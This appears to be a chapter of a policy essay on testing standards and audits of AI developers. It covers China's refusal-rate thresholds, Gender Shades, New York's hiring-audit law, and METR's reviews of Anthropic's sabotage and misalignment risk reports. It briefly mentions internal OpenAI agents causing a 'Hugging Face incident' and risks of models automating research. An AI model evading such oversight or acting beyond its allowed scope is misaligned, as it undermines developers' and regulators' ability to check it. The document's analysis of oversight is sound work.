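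The four-fifths rule has lasted since 1978 partly because it is so easy to apply, but it is crude. Taken alone, it flags a hiring tool that selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, although selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. It passes a tool that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, although matching the men's rate would mean selecting 900 more women.

Early standards can also favour established companies, which can afford to send experts to years of meetings and may propose measures that suit their own systems. OpenAI's suggested threshold, for example, uses a score that the company currently calculates with internal code. California requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. Such exemptions reduce compliance costs for small companies but don't change who chooses the measures.

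While regulators wait for better methods, each developer evaluates its own work. China, however, has shown that regulators can set numerical limits for at least some AI risks. Its 2025 standard for generative AI covers 31 kinds of risk and includes quantitative thresholds. A 2024 predecessor required developers to test a model on at least 300 questions from a bank of questions it should refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95% of them. It also had to refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, which prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

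Under the Chinese test, a model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That might be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. Much of the testing also concerns political content, and setting a precise limit doesn't make censorship a good objective. Still, the test weakens the argument that AI changes too quickly for any numerical standard.

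A sensible compromise would be to standardise reporting and test methods first and set limits later. Developers would have to report how many attempts they gave a model, which tools it had, how they handled cheating and how uncertain the result was. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean publishing all three of METR's estimates, not just the most convenient one. Regulators could then compare models and learn which results predict harm before choosing a threshold. Companies could also replace a poor test more easily if no legal limit depended on it.

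Regulators who start with reporting risk never setting limits. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard method for boiler trials in 1884, mainly to measure how well boilers performed. It published its code for building safe boilers about 30 years later, after a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905. Regulators could avoid some of that delay by setting a date for the first limits in the same law that requires reporting, and by requiring a published reason if they miss it.

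## What audits have been shown to change

Rules about testing and reporting do little unless someone checks that companies follow them, and in many industries auditors do the checking. An accountant who audits a company's finances compares them with agreed accounting rules, can inspect the bank records, has professional training and may not own shares in the client. If the accountant won't approve the accounts, investors and lenders take notice. AI audits likewise need criteria, access, competence, independence and some consequence for a company that fails, but few so far have had all five.

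### Auditing a product before launch

A company's own staff have the best access, and they can find a problem before it harms anyone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes a procedure for internal audits designed by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. One of its hypothetical examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

The auditors begin with *scoping*, in which they read the plans for the booth and the company's AI principles and consider whom the product could harm. For *mapping*, they interview the people building the booth and start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system could fail, how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. For example, the booth might miss older people's smiles. In *artifact collection*, they gather documents about the model and its training data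 and note any documents the team never wrote.

During *testing*, the auditors try to make the booth fail, for instance by comparing its error rates for different groups, and rank the risks they find. In the last stage, *reflection*, they compare the results with the company's principles and write a plan for reducing the risks. Managers then decide whether to launch, and the auditors track whether the team makes the promised changes.

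Starting this early would avoid the late red-teaming that Ren and colleagues found in China. But Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and outsiders may never see what the auditors find. The procedure also offers little help to an auditor whose boss hints that the product should pass. The paper explains how to run an audit, but its examples are hypothetical, so it provides no evidence that audited products turn out better.

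### Naming companies in public

Outside auditors are more independent but usually have much less access. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru avoided this problem by testing commercial products that required no special permission. They ran photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries through gender-classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies and then published them with the companies' names.

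Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

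All three companies from the first audit had released new versions that made far fewer errors. Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those the other three had before the publicity, which suggests that the publicity made a difference. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The three companies named in the first audit also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, so some of their improvement may have been specific to the test. And a lower error rate doesn't settle whether anyone should use such software on job applicants or criminal suspects. Still, the drops of 18 to 30 percentage points are large, and they came in little more than a year.

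### An audit law with few audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratios used in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

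In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied compliance by having 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might believe that a recruiter's involvement exempts its tool, or might be ignoring the law. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but an employer with a worse result has a good reason not to publish it, since a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit.

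The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years.

The fines are less trivial than they look. A first violation costs $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day counts separately, so 30 days of illegal use could cost

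$500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000

But employers have little reason to worry about a fine if the city seldom finds violations. Applicants can't do much to help the city find them, because people who never learn that software rejected them don't know to complain.

The two audits differed most in who had control. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the products, tested them all on the same photographs and published the results regardless of what the companies wanted. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies and arranges the audit. The software companies also had an obvious number to improve, and their results appeared next to their competitors'. Employers publish their ratios on scattered websites, where hardly anyone compares them, and the New York law does not stop an employer with a poor ratio from using the tool.

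### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

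The experiment shows that auditors doing the same kind of audit can report much more honestly when the audited company doesn't control the audit, and that companies may respond by changing what they do. AI developers generally still choose who reviews them. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment, and it took place where a legal limit and a regulator already existed.

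### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy lead who defended the staged release of GPT-2, now works on AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company as well as its products. An audit of this scope could have covered the internal tests behind the Hugging Face incident, which an audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed.

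Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much an audit checks. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. If the company's information is accurate, an outsider could conclude that competent people found no serious problem in that system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company, so an outsider could have some confidence in how the company manages those risks.

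AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, so outsiders would no longer need to trust the company. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Depending on the level, auditors would need to interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, computing use and decision records. Companies could use their own premises to show the most sensitive material to a few auditors. Each finding would have conditions under which it expires, because a new model or tool can make an accurate audit misleading within days.

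To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs at AI companies. They propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also call for research into how to pay auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, an approach the Gujarat results support.

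There is still little evidence that such audits would improve safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government institutes found safety problems in tests before release and that developers then fixed them. This shows that outsiders can find problems a company missed, but not how often they do, or whether companies would respond as well to findings that would delay a profitable model. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would gain influence and probably business if governments adopted the proposal.

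### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a regular outside audit of a frontier developer. They started with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) contains METR's most detailed objections.

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher there within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

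METR saw the survey questions, a private supplement to the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. METR objected to the survey on several grounds. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 people who put it at 1%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide on a stricter safety level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had also shown that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

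Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But people may find it harder to defend an alarming answer to a colleague than to tick a box.

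METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument tried to rule out only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. The difference matters because a company can reach a correct conclusion by a method that will fail on the next model.

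Anthropic's response was modest. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and prepared a second version of the review without its objection to that statement. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original version, which avoids making the first report look better than it was. METR also asked for a "less than 1%" answer, a larger sample, more neutral wording and other measures of research speed. Anthropic's August report included an estimate of how much progress had accelerated, but the company was already monitoring this before the review, so the estimate can't be attributed entirely to the review.

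METR's review took nine weeks from its official start on 6 March to publication. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than the one under review. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic already had Mythos-class models in February, before METR began.

### More access and more redactions

METR's access improved over the year, and its right to publish changed too.

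| Work by METR, 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| May review | Private supplement, survey questions and written answers | Veto it or redact it, but did neither |
| October review | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto it or redact it, but did neither |
| November assessment | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus staff interviews | Redact private information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
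| Embedded team, from October | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Redact narrow categories, without a veto over findings |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

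Anthropic redacted nothing from the two reviews based on limited access but redacted a great deal from the assessment with the deepest access. A lack of redactions can therefore mean that the reviewers saw little worth hiding. For the November work, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings. It also published a list of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

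According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers carried out the November assessment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, falls within that interval, so even reviewers with exceptional access could not determine whether the company had passed it. Members of the METR team also disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

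Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Of everything that followed the reviews, this looks most like a change in a company's official position, although METR's work may not have caused it.

METR has also worked with other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The subject was well chosen, since OpenAI's internal agents caused the Hugging Face incident four months later. The study evidently didn't lead OpenAI to monitor the tests involved in the incident, but a short pilot on a broad question couldn't be expected to find every unmonitored system.

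### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for other companies.

Anthropic carried out the first part fairly quickly. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without permission, and can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't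 reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, so some of the pressure probably came from the evaluators.

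METR is the only organisation with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, but it has Anthropic's lowest tier of access and needs permission to publish. A middle tier would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

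By the end of November, the embedded team had been in place for only about six weeks. METR and Anthropic had started the November assessment earlier under separate terms, so it doesn't test the new arrangement. A better test will come when the team finds something that would embarrass Anthropic or delay a model.

### Whether METR can be a real check

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, which exclude auditors with close personal relationships to the people they audit.

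METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which avoids the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid their auditors. However, Scripps News reports that AI companies give METR free access to their models, which METR also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally. A group that needs the newest models for its research depends somewhat on the companies that provide them, even without being paid.

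Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority. A bank can't send its examiners home because it dislikes their conclusions, and their regulator can order changes. Mother Jones also says the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

A reviewer without legal power can still influence companies. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such power, and three companies improved their products after their audit. Unlike them, METR has access to private information. It could also threaten to resign publicly, which would hurt a company that had advertised its openness. But METR would lose its access by resigning, so it has a reason to tolerate small disagreements.

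### What the laws and the accord require

Governments have so far required developers to disclose how they use outside assessments more often than they have required audits. Under California's SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to hire any. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice generally commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

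In 2025, California legislators proposed two ways to build up an auditing profession. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct, which addresses competence and independence. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would be a strong incentive to take part, but it could also be risky, because organisations that compete for developers' business may be tempted to certify them too easily, and an injured person would then find it harder to win in court.

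In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores a bad finding may face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Because the pledge allows either auditors or evaluators, a company could invite someone to test a single model and never let anyone examine how the company makes decisions.

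Amodei's November proposal goes furthest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and that regulators could block the training, internal use or sale of a model if they judged its risks unacceptable. This would give audits a consequence they now lack, but regulators would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

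### Auditing without agreed criteria

An audit against a company's own policy can't show whether that policy is strict enough. Anthropic, for example, could pass such an audit by carrying out its own plan for models that speed up AI research, without meeting the stricter recommendations it makes for the industry. A weaker policy would make the audit easier to pass.

METR's May review went further by examining whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. But METR had no agreed definition of "very low" risk, and it had to choose its own labels for how serious each objection was. Other competent reviewers could have read the same evidence and decided that the survey's flaws were critical, and readers would have had no standard for choosing between the two judgments.

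Supporters of auditing reply that auditors can help develop the criteria. When Buolamwini and Gebru began, there was no accepted limit on errors in gender classification. They assembled a balanced set of photographs and reported results for combinations of skin type and gender, and companies then improved on that measure. METR's objections to the survey could also become criteria. For example, a rule that surveys must let employees give a probability below 1% is easy to check and would apply to any company that uses such surveys.

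Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures rather than accept the company's, though they also say auditing needs meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet. Auditors who work with several developers are well placed to write those standards, because they can see which practices caught problems and which only produced documents. They could publish their criteria before seeing a company's results, so that neither side can adjust the criteria to fit the results.

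Auditors can learn some criteria from experience, such as how to run a good survey or how quickly staff should answer an alert. But they can't learn the acceptable risk of a catastrophe in the same way, because that is partly a question about whose interests count. Auditors who need the company's invitation are also poorly placed to set a limit that the company might not meet.

American accountants wrote their own auditing standards and reviewed one another's work until 2002, when Congress created an oversight board after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had approved its accounts while earning large fees from it for other services. Brundage and colleagues use that board as the model for their auditor of auditors.
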